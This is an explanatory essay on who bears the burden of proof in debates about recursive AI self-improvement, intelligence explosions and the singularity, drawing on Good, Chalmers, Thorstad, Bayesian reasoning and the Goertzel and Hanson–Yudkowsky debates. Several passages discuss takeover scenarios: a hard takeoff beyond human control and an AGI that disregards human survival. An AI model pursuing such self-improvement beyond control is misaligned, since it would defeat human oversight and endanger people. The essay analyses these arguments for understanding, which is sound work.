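# Who must prove what about rapid AI self-improvement: burden of proof and the record of AI progress

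## The claims in dispute

The dispute over rapid AI self-improvement is about a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research could help build better systems, which could then help build still better ones. Some people expect this loop to take machines far past human ability within a short time. Others think that is improbable or impossible, or say that the people who expect it have not made their case. Both camps usually start from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

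Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design machines better than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

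Good needed only a few lines for this. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People build a machine that designs machines better than any person can.
2. People managed to design that machine. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than itself.
3. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors.
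4. Each machine does what it is able to do.
5. A series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

Good left step 3 unstated. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the whole argument rests on it: machines must be able to repeat the design process, round after round. Step 2 is also less secure than it looks. A better designer might only arrive at the same design sooner. And large teams design AI systems, so a machine that beats any one engineer may still not beat the organisation that built it. (A defender can answer that one program can run as thousands of copies. That is true, provided there are enough computers to run them on.)

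Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion does not include a rate of improvement. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but none reaches 120. An explosion also requires either gains that stay large or rounds of improvement that get shorter. Chalmers treats the shortening of rounds as a separate idea, the "speed explosion". If computer designers need two years of work to double computing speed, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and the total time never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop this process long before speed became infinite. Chalmers grants this but replies that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere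 near those limits.

For decades, people could do little more than argue about the self-improvement loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

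### Four terms that come apart

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a computer program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition follows Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, requires only roughly the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Under both definitions, AGI is much less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

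*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense it has already begun. Some researchers want a stricter usage. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reserves "strong" self-improvement for systems that get better at improving themselves, and finds that no deployed system has convincingly done so. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists today, because they define it differently.

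An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement in which progress speeds up over many rounds and does not fade out. Chan and colleagues have in mind an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that a demonstrated gain in a system's ability to make improvements does not imply sustained acceleration if it covers only a few generations.

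The *singularity hypothesis* is the claim that an intelligence explosion will quickly take AI far beyond human ability and break the continuity of human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described the break as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Mathematicians use "singularity" to mean a quantity that goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a literal infinity.

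An engineer can accept AGI and recursive self-improvement but reject the intelligence explosion. She might expect AGI within ten years, and expect it to rewrite the software that trains its successor so that the next system costs a third less to train. The one after that would cost a tenth less again, and then the savings would stop because the easy ones had been made. The philosopher David Thorstad argues from a similar position in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if the engineer changed her mind about the savings and came to expect ten years of AI progress in one, she could still reject the singularity hypothesis, because she might expect drug trials, factories and courts to keep taking about as long as they do now.

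### Five strengths of claim

People also assert the same thing with very different force. Take "fast self-improvement" to mean an intelligence explosion. Someone who defends it may be defending any of these:

1. It is logically possible. The description contains no contradiction.
2. It is physically possible. The laws of nature, and the energy and materials within reach, allow it.
3. It has a non-negligible chance, one high enough to be worth planning for.
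4. It is likely, meaning more probable than not.
5. It is likely soon, meaning more probable than not before some stated date, years or a few decades away.

Establishing claim 1 takes only a coherent story, and Good's argument comes close to being one. Establishing claim 2 takes some physics and engineering. Thorstad objects that defenders of the singularity hypothesis must give strong arguments for it and have not done so. His objection concerns claims 3 to 5; he does not call the hypothesis physically impossible.

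Evidence for a later claim on this list also supports the earlier ones, and refuting an earlier claim also refutes the later ones. Good evidence that an explosion is likely soon is also evidence that it is possible, and a proof that physics forbids it would refute every claim from 2 onward. But showing that an explosion is physically possible does not establish any particular probability, and refuting a forecast for 2030 does not show that an explosion can never happen. A person can, however, hold claim 3 without first proving claim 2. Someone unsure whether physics allows an explosion can still give it a 5 percent chance, so long as they think it at least 5 percent probable that physics does allow it.

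Good made the strongest claim on the list. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so the dated forecast failed. It is harder to say how much this counts against the claims without a date, since a missed deadline can be a sign of a bad theory or only of a bad guess about timing.

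Chalmers defended a more guarded version with three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first premise and defines "soon after" as within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of writing. His argument is therefore a conditional version of claim 4 with a very long deadline.

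The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, criticized the qualifier "absent defeaters". He had heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk and took the phrase to cover anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the argument claims little more than that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers explicitly rejects that reading in the published paper because it would make the conclusion trivial. If the machines tried to improve themselves and found the problem too hard, that would count against his argument rather than as a defeater. Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers would not define the levels of AI. The paper defines them better than the talk apparently did, though "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" is still vague.

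In many disputes about self-improvement, one side defends a weak claim while the other attacks a strong one. Genewein and colleagues write that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". A critic who answers that nobody has shown it will happen is right but does not contradict them. The same person can also switch claims within an argument, as when an enthusiast forecasts a date and then, under pressure, argues only that no one has proved rapid self-improvement impossible. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, a reply to commentators, presents two theses, that people should take the possibility seriously and that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless certain defeating conditions hold. A reader can accept the first for reasons that give almost no support to the second. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a parallel point about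 arguments for AI-caused extinction, where people often treat evidence for one step in a chain as evidence for the whole chain.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it would happen, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The sample is small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people and found many of the 25 through personal contacts or through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. The interviews still show that people who know the subject well can agree that recursive improvement is possible and disagree deeply about how likely it is.

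Sceptics tend to give one of three replies. The first, "You must prove it", places the burden of proof on whoever predicts an explosion, and how reasonable that is depends on which of the five claims they have made. The second, "Decades have passed without success", appeals to the record. This complaint was already familiar in 1993, when Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The third, "It cannot happen", is the most ambitious because it denies claim 1 or claim 2, and proving it would settle the dispute.

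### Turning the dispute into probabilities

Claims 3, 4 and 5 are about probability, so it helps to have a way of stating how evidence should change one. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. A *prior* is the credence held before a given piece of evidence is considered. The *Bayes factor* of that evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule that connects them, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

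new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a woman wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. Given the season, she starts with a credence of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. She looks out and sees a wet pavement. After rain, the pavement is wet 90 percent of the time. Without rain, it is wet on 15 percent of mornings because of the street cleaners. The Bayes factor is 90 divided by 15, or 6. Her new odds of rain are 6 to 4, or a credence of 60 percent.

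Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but its Bayes factor has to allow for what she already knows. If she notices that the road is wet too, she learns almost nothing, since the cleaners would have wetted both. She would learn a lot from wet rooftops. An observation that is equally probable either way has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change her odds.

A hypothesis can remain improbable despite a large Bayes factor in its favor if its prior probability is low enough. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about one person in 15,000. A certain eye feature appears in 70 percent of people with the syndrome and 7 percent of people without it, so finding the feature multiplies the odds of the syndrome by 10. The patient's chance of having it is still only about one in 1,500.

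The same arithmetic explains how two reasonable people can respond to one piece of AI news by defending different claims. Suppose the news has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an intelligence explosion. Someone who started at 1 percent moves to about 9 percent, which is non-negligible but far from "likely". Someone who started at 20 percent moves to about 71 percent. If they agree on the Bayes factor, their disagreement is about the prior.

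A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good, who was a Bayesian as well as a theorist of machines, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that any evidence that turned up could change his mind. Someone who says that fast self-improvement cannot happen, and means that its probability is zero, holds a position that no future observation could change and that only a proof would justify.

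## What a burden of proof is, and when one side carries more of it

A *burden of proof* is a requirement to have or give enough support for a position. The phrase comes from the courts. According to *On the Burden of Proof* (1997), it originally referred to a judge's decision about which party had to prove the claims that the court did not already accept as true. Ordinary arguments have no judge, so people assign the burden to each other. A sceptic who says "You must prove it" to someone predicting an intelligence explosion usually means that the forecaster needs better support than the sceptic does, and that without it the sceptic wins by default.

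Textbooks on reasoning often treat this kind of uneven burden as normal. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that it is an exception. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A burden is uneven when one side has to give better evidence or better arguments than the other.
2. An uneven burden is legitimate only if it helps the people involved achieve the aim of what they are doing.
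3. Courts and formal debates have main aims other than truth, and uneven burdens serve those aims.
4. When the aim is truth, an uneven burden usually gets in the way.
5. So in an inquiry aimed at truth, everyone owes reasons for what they claim, apart from a few special cases.

Debates are the easy example for step 3. Under the rules of one debating society, an adjudicator must let a team's factual error stand unless the other team points it out. This rule helps test how well people debate, though it would be an absurd way to find out who is right. Courts are a harder example because they do care about the facts. Dare and Kingsbury use the case of Chris Fowlie, a campaigner for marijuana law reform in New Zealand. Police found marijuana in his pocket, but the court dismissed the charge because the search was illegal. A court that cared above all about truth could have admitted the evidence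 and dealt with the police separately. In their domestic example, a handyman whose own ladder is too short may want some assurance before he climbs the householder's, and it is up to the householder to give it. Nobody has to show that the ladder is dangerous, because avoiding a fall matters more than knowing the truth about the ladder.

Dare and Kingsbury's main example for step 4 is the history of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight it rejected out of 67 submissions. A controlled trial clearly supported the bacterial theory in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury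 think doctors went wrong by treating the acid theory as true until somebody produced overwhelming evidence against it.

Dare and Kingsbury concede that the example is partly a safety case, like the ladder. They quote a critic who points out that acid-suppressing drugs already healed about 95 percent of patients within weeks and were very safe, while the antibiotics had known side effects. But a doctor in 1988 could have believed the bacterial theory and kept prescribing the old drugs for a while, because the side effects were a reason to change treatment slowly and had no bearing on what causes ulcers.

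Dare and Kingsbury say that defenders and challengers of an established theory face the same standard of proof. The defender often seems to have less to prove because that side has already met the standard, mostly through earlier researchers' work, which the defender can cite. They allow some exceptions, where an uneven burden helps people get at the truth. For example, tax law makes people prove their own income because they keep the records.

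### Having evidence and supplying arguments

The tax example suggests that unevenness might be more common in honest inquiry than Dare and Kingsbury allow. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) think the trouble is that "burden of proof" covers both an *attitudinal burden*, the requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes, and a *dialectical burden*, the requirement to supply arguments in a discussion. They compare this to the difference between needing a visa and having to show it. A foreign visitor needs a visa the whole time she is in the United States, but she only has to show it occasionally, such as at the airport.

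In much of the literature, "burden of proof" means the dialectical burden. Bodlović (2020), for example, describes it broadly as an obligation to support a position once an opponent challenges it. Once the forecaster has given an argument, this burden can move to the sceptic, whose turn it is to answer. The attitudinal burden does not move, because a person who has evidence for a belief still needs that evidence.

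Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury that the attitudinal burden is even whenever people only want the truth. They reason that a person's credences in a claim and in its denial always add up to 100 percent, so she cannot hold the claim to a strict standard and its denial to a loose one. For example, if new evidence raises her credence in an intelligence explosion from 20 to 30 percent, it lowers her credence that there will be none from 80 to 70 percent.

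The dialectical burden is a different matter, because people have limited time and cannot argue about everything. Aijaz and colleagues describe three situations in which it is reasonable to expect more argument from one side:

- Someone says something obvious, or speaks with authority. If a stranger says that his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should explain why.
- Someone says something outrageous. A person who claims that the Crimean War was faked should give a reason before others spend an afternoon on it. The reason need not be conclusive: a leaked document might be enough to make the claim worth discussing.
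- One side has the evidence. This is the taxpayer's situation.

Like taxpayers, AI companies hold the records needed to check their claims. An outsider could hardly have produced Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI completes with only high-level supervision. If an employee of such a company says that AI is greatly speeding up its research, it makes sense to ask the company for the data rather than ask an outside sceptic to prove otherwise. But the company's burden of proof does not make the sceptic's doubts more likely to be correct.

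How much a speaker must do to support a claim also depends on who needs to be convinced. Aijaz and colleagues retell a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After one of his concerts, a man said he had written an essay showing that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did, and the man accused him of lying. Steuermann's authority is enough if the goal is for bystanders to learn the truth, but he may have to play the music from memory in front of the man if the goal is for the two of them to agree.

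### Plausibility, costs and single steps

Two people can accept the same standard of evidence and still need very different amounts of new evidence. *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) uses the term *evidential burden* for the strength of evidence a claim needs given how plausible it was beforehand. (Massimo Pigliucci also criticized Chalmers's talk.) Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 1 percent needs a Bayes factor of 99. This difference comes entirely from their priors. Both people update in the same way, so the attitudinal burden is the same for both.

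The evidential burden leaves out the consequences of error. A *prudential burden* arises when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In Pigliucci and Boudry's example, a chemist who only wants to know whether a food additive is harmful has no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. A health official does, because letting a poison onto the market is worse than keeping out something harmless. Which error is worse depends on the case. People put up with false alarms from a smoke detector because a missed fire is much worse, while criminal courts would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Plausibility still matters, and Pigliucci and Boudry warn that officials who look only at the consequences of error and ignore the priors could end up paralysed.

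They also adopt a distinction from the legal theorist Henry Prakken and his colleagues. A *global* burden concerns what a person ultimately wants to establish and stays with that person for the whole discussion, while a *local* burden concerns one step and can pass back and forth. Suppose a forecaster predicts an intelligence explosion by 2035 and a sceptic answers that a shortage of chips will prevent it. The sceptic now has to give some support for her claim about chips. If she produces figures on chip supply, the forecaster has to respond, perhaps by arguing that better algorithms will make up the difference, and he still has to establish his original forecast.

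A sceptic can avoid a global burden by asserting very little, for instance by only pointing out a gap in the forecaster's argument. But few sceptics stop there, and one who says that an explosion probably will not happen, or that nobody needs to plan for one, is making a claim and must give reasons for it.

### Four rules for placing the burden

There are four common rules for deciding which side must prove its case, and in the debate over fast AI self-improvement, each can put the burden on either side.

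Pigliucci and Boudry show that the rule that **the burden is on whoever makes the positive claim** fails as a matter of logic. Any statement that something exists can be restated as a denial, and any denial can be restated as an affirmation. For example, "There is a spider in the bath" means the same as "It is false that everything in the bath is something other than a spider." The restatement comes naturally with self-improvement, since a sceptic who denies that an intelligence explosion will happen is making the positive claim that the speeding-up ends at some early round of improvement, perhaps the first.

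Pigliucci and Boudry also give an example that needs no rewording. Historians affirm a positive claim, that the Nazis used the gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, but the burden of proof is on anyone who denies it because the evidence for it has already been presented.

**The burden is on whoever departs from expert opinion.** This is close to Pigliucci and Boudry's own view. They want priors to rest on shared background knowledge, and they think agreement among the relevant experts is the best available guide to it. For example, they put the burden on people who believe that aliens visit the earth, because most astronomers find such visits exceedingly improbable. A believer may reply that ufologists are the real experts, but Pigliucci and Boudry answer that ufologists have not persuaded other scientists of their expertise.

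The rule depends on expert consensus, and experts only partly agree about self-improvement. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed agreed that recursive improvement is possible, so a person who calls it impossible departs from expert opinion. But the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The burden therefore tends to fall on the person who expects explosive growth if university researchers are the relevant experts, but it may well fall on the person who rules it out if company researchers are. There are reasons to prefer either group, since company researchers see unpublished results but also have money at stake.

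**The burden is on whoever departs from the status quo.** People still direct AI research, and nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. If that is the status quo, anyone who forecasts an explosion carries the burden. But the status quo can also mean the current trend. AI's share of the research work at Anthropic rose fast in 2026, and under this reading, anyone who expects that share to level off next year would have to explain what will cause the change.

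Speaking first seems a poor reason to carry the burden of proof, because who speaks first can change while the evidence stays the same. If a forecaster opens with "There will be an intelligence explosion", she has made the first claim and would carry the burden. If she opens with "Why do you think there won't be one?" and the sceptic answers that returns always diminish, the sceptic has made the first claim and would carry it instead. Dare and Kingsbury cite experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Bailenson in which people tended to place the burden on whoever started an argument, but they deny that this makes the practice right.

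In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) finds more broadly that rules based on a claim's form, on degree of belief and on consequences all fail to help philosophers assign burdens of proof, even though law seems to offer a model. He considers this a serious gap because it is then hard to see how philosophers could resolve many of their most important questions.

The dispute over self-improvement has the same difficulty. Rules based on a claim's form run into the problem with positive claims. A rule based on degree of belief might place the burden on the less plausible claim, but the two sides disagree about how plausible an intelligence explosion is. Placing the burden on whoever is more confident does not help much either, because someone who gives an explosion a 3 percent chance is as confident as someone who gives it 97. The consequences of an explosion can be a good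 reason to prepare for one, but they do not make it more probable.

A forecaster who puts the probability of rapid AI self-improvement at 97 percent and a sceptic who puts it at 3 percent both need evidence for their numbers. It is still sensible to ask for more argument from someone who has the records, or whose claim nobody has had a chance to examine. But since the rules fail, a sceptic needs some reason beyond the lack of proof to conclude that rapid self-improvement probably won't happen.

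### Whether degrees of belief need a burden at all

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford gave a reason in 2007 not to worry much about the missing rule. A jury has to convict or acquit, so it needs a threshold, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", and a rule for what happens when the evidence falls short. People in a discussion often have no decision to make and may only want to know how strongly to believe something. Suppose a sceptic gives an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance, hears a good argument from a forecaster with a Bayes factor of 3, and moves to 25 percent. The forecaster hasn't proved anything, and the sceptic still thinks an explosion unlikely, but both can be satisfied with the conversation without needing a burden of proof. Aijaz and colleagues report the view that talking of a burden has little point unless some action depends on whether a person's conviction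 passes a threshold.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends using legal ideas outside the courts, which Hahn and Oaksford had called a "hasty transference". It draws on an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which a property owner wants an investor to put money into his property and an opponent wants her to keep it. If the investor remains in doubt, she will not invest, so the owner loses unless he persuades her, while his opponent can win without saying anything. Wigmore called this the risk of nonpersuasion, and in his example it arises outside court.

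The example shows that uneven burdens arise in everyday life, but doubt counts in favour of one side only because the investor has to choose whether to pay. If she were merely curious about what the property will be worth, her doubt would favour neither side. So the example fits Hahn and Oaksford's account at least as well as it fits the reply. Like the investor, a minister deciding whether to spend money on preparing for an intelligence explosion needs some threshold, and where to put it depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. A reader who only wants to know how likely an explosion is doesn't need one.

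### Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

A dispute from 2010 shows how these burdens differ in practice. Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI through OpenCog, an open-source project. He had also held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety. After he wrote about his work online, people influenced by the institute filled the comments with warnings that he might kill everyone. He replied that October in a post, which IEET also carried, about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

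Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had written on the subject. He had not found "a clear logical argument" for the Scary Idea anywhere. So he put one together himself from conversations and online material. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
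2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI whose values were only roughly human would probably drift away from them quickly.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that the AGI improves itself repeatedly and becomes massively more intelligent, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

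Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others, including the third, which is closest to an intelligence explosion. He had seen no careful arguments for them. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds, and he considered one very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright human. In response to the objection that the Scary Idea might be true even if nobody had demonstrated it, he said that showing something is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

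The answers came mostly on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters, in a thread headed *Ben Goertzel* (2010), and they disagreed with one another. One commenter found the complaint odd because Goertzel's reconstruction matched what people had been writing on the forum. Another was shocked that someone so well read could say the idea had not been laid out, and a third pointed to a two-page conference paper. Others argued for the conclusion directly. One compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in its untested parts, and said that a self-improving AGI would probably have them in the part meant to keep people alive. One participant conceded that if nobody could link to a well-structured statement of the argument, the institute should make writing one a high priority.

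Goertzel described his earlier conversations with the institute's people similarly. When he asked why his system would kill everyone, they would say that the argument was complex and that he should read LessWrong. When he asked for a systematic version, they would say that nobody who understood the argument had had time to write one. Three days after his post, a follow-up on the forum, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute for a formal and systematic summary of what it expected AGI researchers to do, and why.

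The institute had not met its dialectical burden. It was making a dramatic claim that most people in the field rejected, and those who accepted the claim had reason to tell researchers to abandon their work. It was therefore fair to expect a connected argument in one place. A few hundred blog posts are a poor substitute, even if they contain every premise. The reply that Goertzel had reconstructed the argument correctly might satisfy readers who already accepted the premises, but Goertzel did not accept them, so it could not satisfy him, much as Steuermann's reputation could not satisfy the man with the essay.

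Whether the institute's staff had good enough evidence for their beliefs is a separate question, which the missing document did not settle. Its absence was some evidence that their argument was bad, though probably weak evidence. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that nobody would have written the argument up by 2010 if it was bad, and a 60 percent chance even if it was good, since the institute was small and its people were busy. The Bayes factor in favour of a good argument is then 60 divided by 80, or 0.75. A reader who initially gave the argument a 50 percent chance of being good should have lowered that to about 43 percent. This estimate concerns only the quality of the argument, and the claim could be true even if the argument for it was bad.

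Goertzel had local burdens of his own and did little to meet them. He wrote that human values are fairly robust because they have changed over time and will go on changing, which would not reassure someone worried about where they might end up. He said that the path to very capable AGI would be gradual but did not say why. He also relied on the opinions of others in the field, naming Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as thinkers who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. But his post helped the discussion by setting out four premises, which let people argue about whether hard takeoffs are likely instead of whether the institute had an argument.

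In January 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a written exchange with Goertzel, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). It opened with a list of points they seemed to agree on. One puzzled reader remarked that Goertzel now appeared to accept a good chance that human-level AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. If the reader was right, Goertzel could think an explosion fairly likely and still say that the institute had never made its case that one would kill everybody.

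## Whether fast self-improvement is an extraordinary claim

A sceptic can set aside the question of who has to prove what and say that fast self-improvement was very improbable to begin with. Thorstad opens his case against the singularity hypothesis this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow exponentially or faster, and to keep doing so until machines are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.
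2. Growth like that is very unusual, so the hypothesis has a low prior.
3. A claim with a low prior needs strong evidence before it becomes credible.
4. Defenders of the hypothesis have not supplied strong evidence.
5. So people should give it a low credence until they do.

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean only that a claim has a low prior probability. Being alarming or resembling science fiction does not make a claim extraordinary in this sense.

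He compares rates of growth to show how much step 1 requires. A quantity that grows 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply by 1,000, and one that doubles every two years takes 20. Most defenders mean something faster, usually *hyperbolic* growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

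Many things grow quickly for a while, but few sustain that growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the acceleration and predicted an infinite population by 2026. About 8 billion people are alive in 2026, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

An intelligence explosion requires less than step 1 does. Ord finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but he also describes faster-than-exponential growth that never heads towards infinity. That would be enough for progress to speed up over many rounds. An explosion could also run for ten years and stop well short of the level described in the comparison with mice. So an intelligence explosion should have a higher prior than the full singularity hypothesis, though that prior may still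 be low.

Step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. A claim with a prior of 1 percent needs a Bayes factor of 99 to reach even odds, while a claim with a prior of 10 percent needs only 9. Thorstad does not put a number on "low" in this argument, so most of the dispute is about step 2.

### Unusual compared with what

People often get a prior from a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Suppose a couple wonder whether the new restaurant on their street will last five years. Half of new restaurants in their city do. None of the last four at that address did, but all three of the owner's other restaurants have. Each class gives a different prior, so the couple have to decide which one resembles the new restaurant in the ways that matter.

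Holden Karnofsky (2021), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compared his own forecasts with several reference classes in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The forecasts concerned AI that could automate the work of advancing science and technology. This is a different claim from an intelligence explosion, but people also object to it as too wild. He suggests that they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says that her startup will be the next Google, for instance, they think of the vast number of startups that were not. She can start from that comparison and then explain what makes her company different.

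Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century is the most important, in one sense or another. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has at best a one-in-1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million.

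Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random pick. Anyone who expects such a long future must also think that people alive today live near its beginning. If humanity has a 10 percent chance of founding a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, the chance of it happening in any one of them is about one in 1,000. He admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own figures and accepts that he has a burden of proof. To get from one in 1,000 to 15 percent, he needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 176.

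Economic growth is closer to the matter of self-improvement. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and the AI that Karnofsky describes might raise this to 100 percent or more. That looks extraordinary to someone who starts the record in 1800. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly sped up. Karnofsky reports that David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which extends the longer trend, implies explosive growth by some time between 2043 and 2065. ("Explosive" here means more than 30 percent a year.)

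Which record is the better guide depends on why growth sped up and then steadied. A common explanation is that wealth supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas created more wealth. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems can do research, wealth can buy more researchers again. Karnofsky therefore suspects that the two steady centuries could be a "blip".

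He has reservations, however. He does not treat the long trend as a main forecast, and the recent steady growth makes him especially sceptical of predictions for 2036 or earlier. The failed population model of 1960 also extended a past acceleration. And an economy can grow faster without any machine becoming much more intelligent. Still, if the loop does close, the growth rates may not need extreme assumptions. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in current models. (Returns are increasing when each further unit of input adds more than the last.)

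### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past transitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the right comparison in late 2008. Their blog posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson's reference class was the few occasions on which growth changed speed. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he pointed out that even great innovations such as fire, writing and computers left the growth rate roughly as it was. Only a handful of exceptions changed it:

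| What was growing | Began | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | about 57 times |

Applying the same range of speed-ups to the present doubling time of 15 years gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself estimated a week to a month. He thought another transition was perhaps already overdue and would take a few years at most.

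Hanson, the sceptic in this debate, expected growth that most people would call extraordinary, but he doubted that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1 percent, thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent, and wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky "to show us" why. The history Hanson cited supports his doubt, because the gains from farming and industry spread widely instead of staying with one group. He also drew a more specific comparison with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set up a team in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team produced remarkable tools but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

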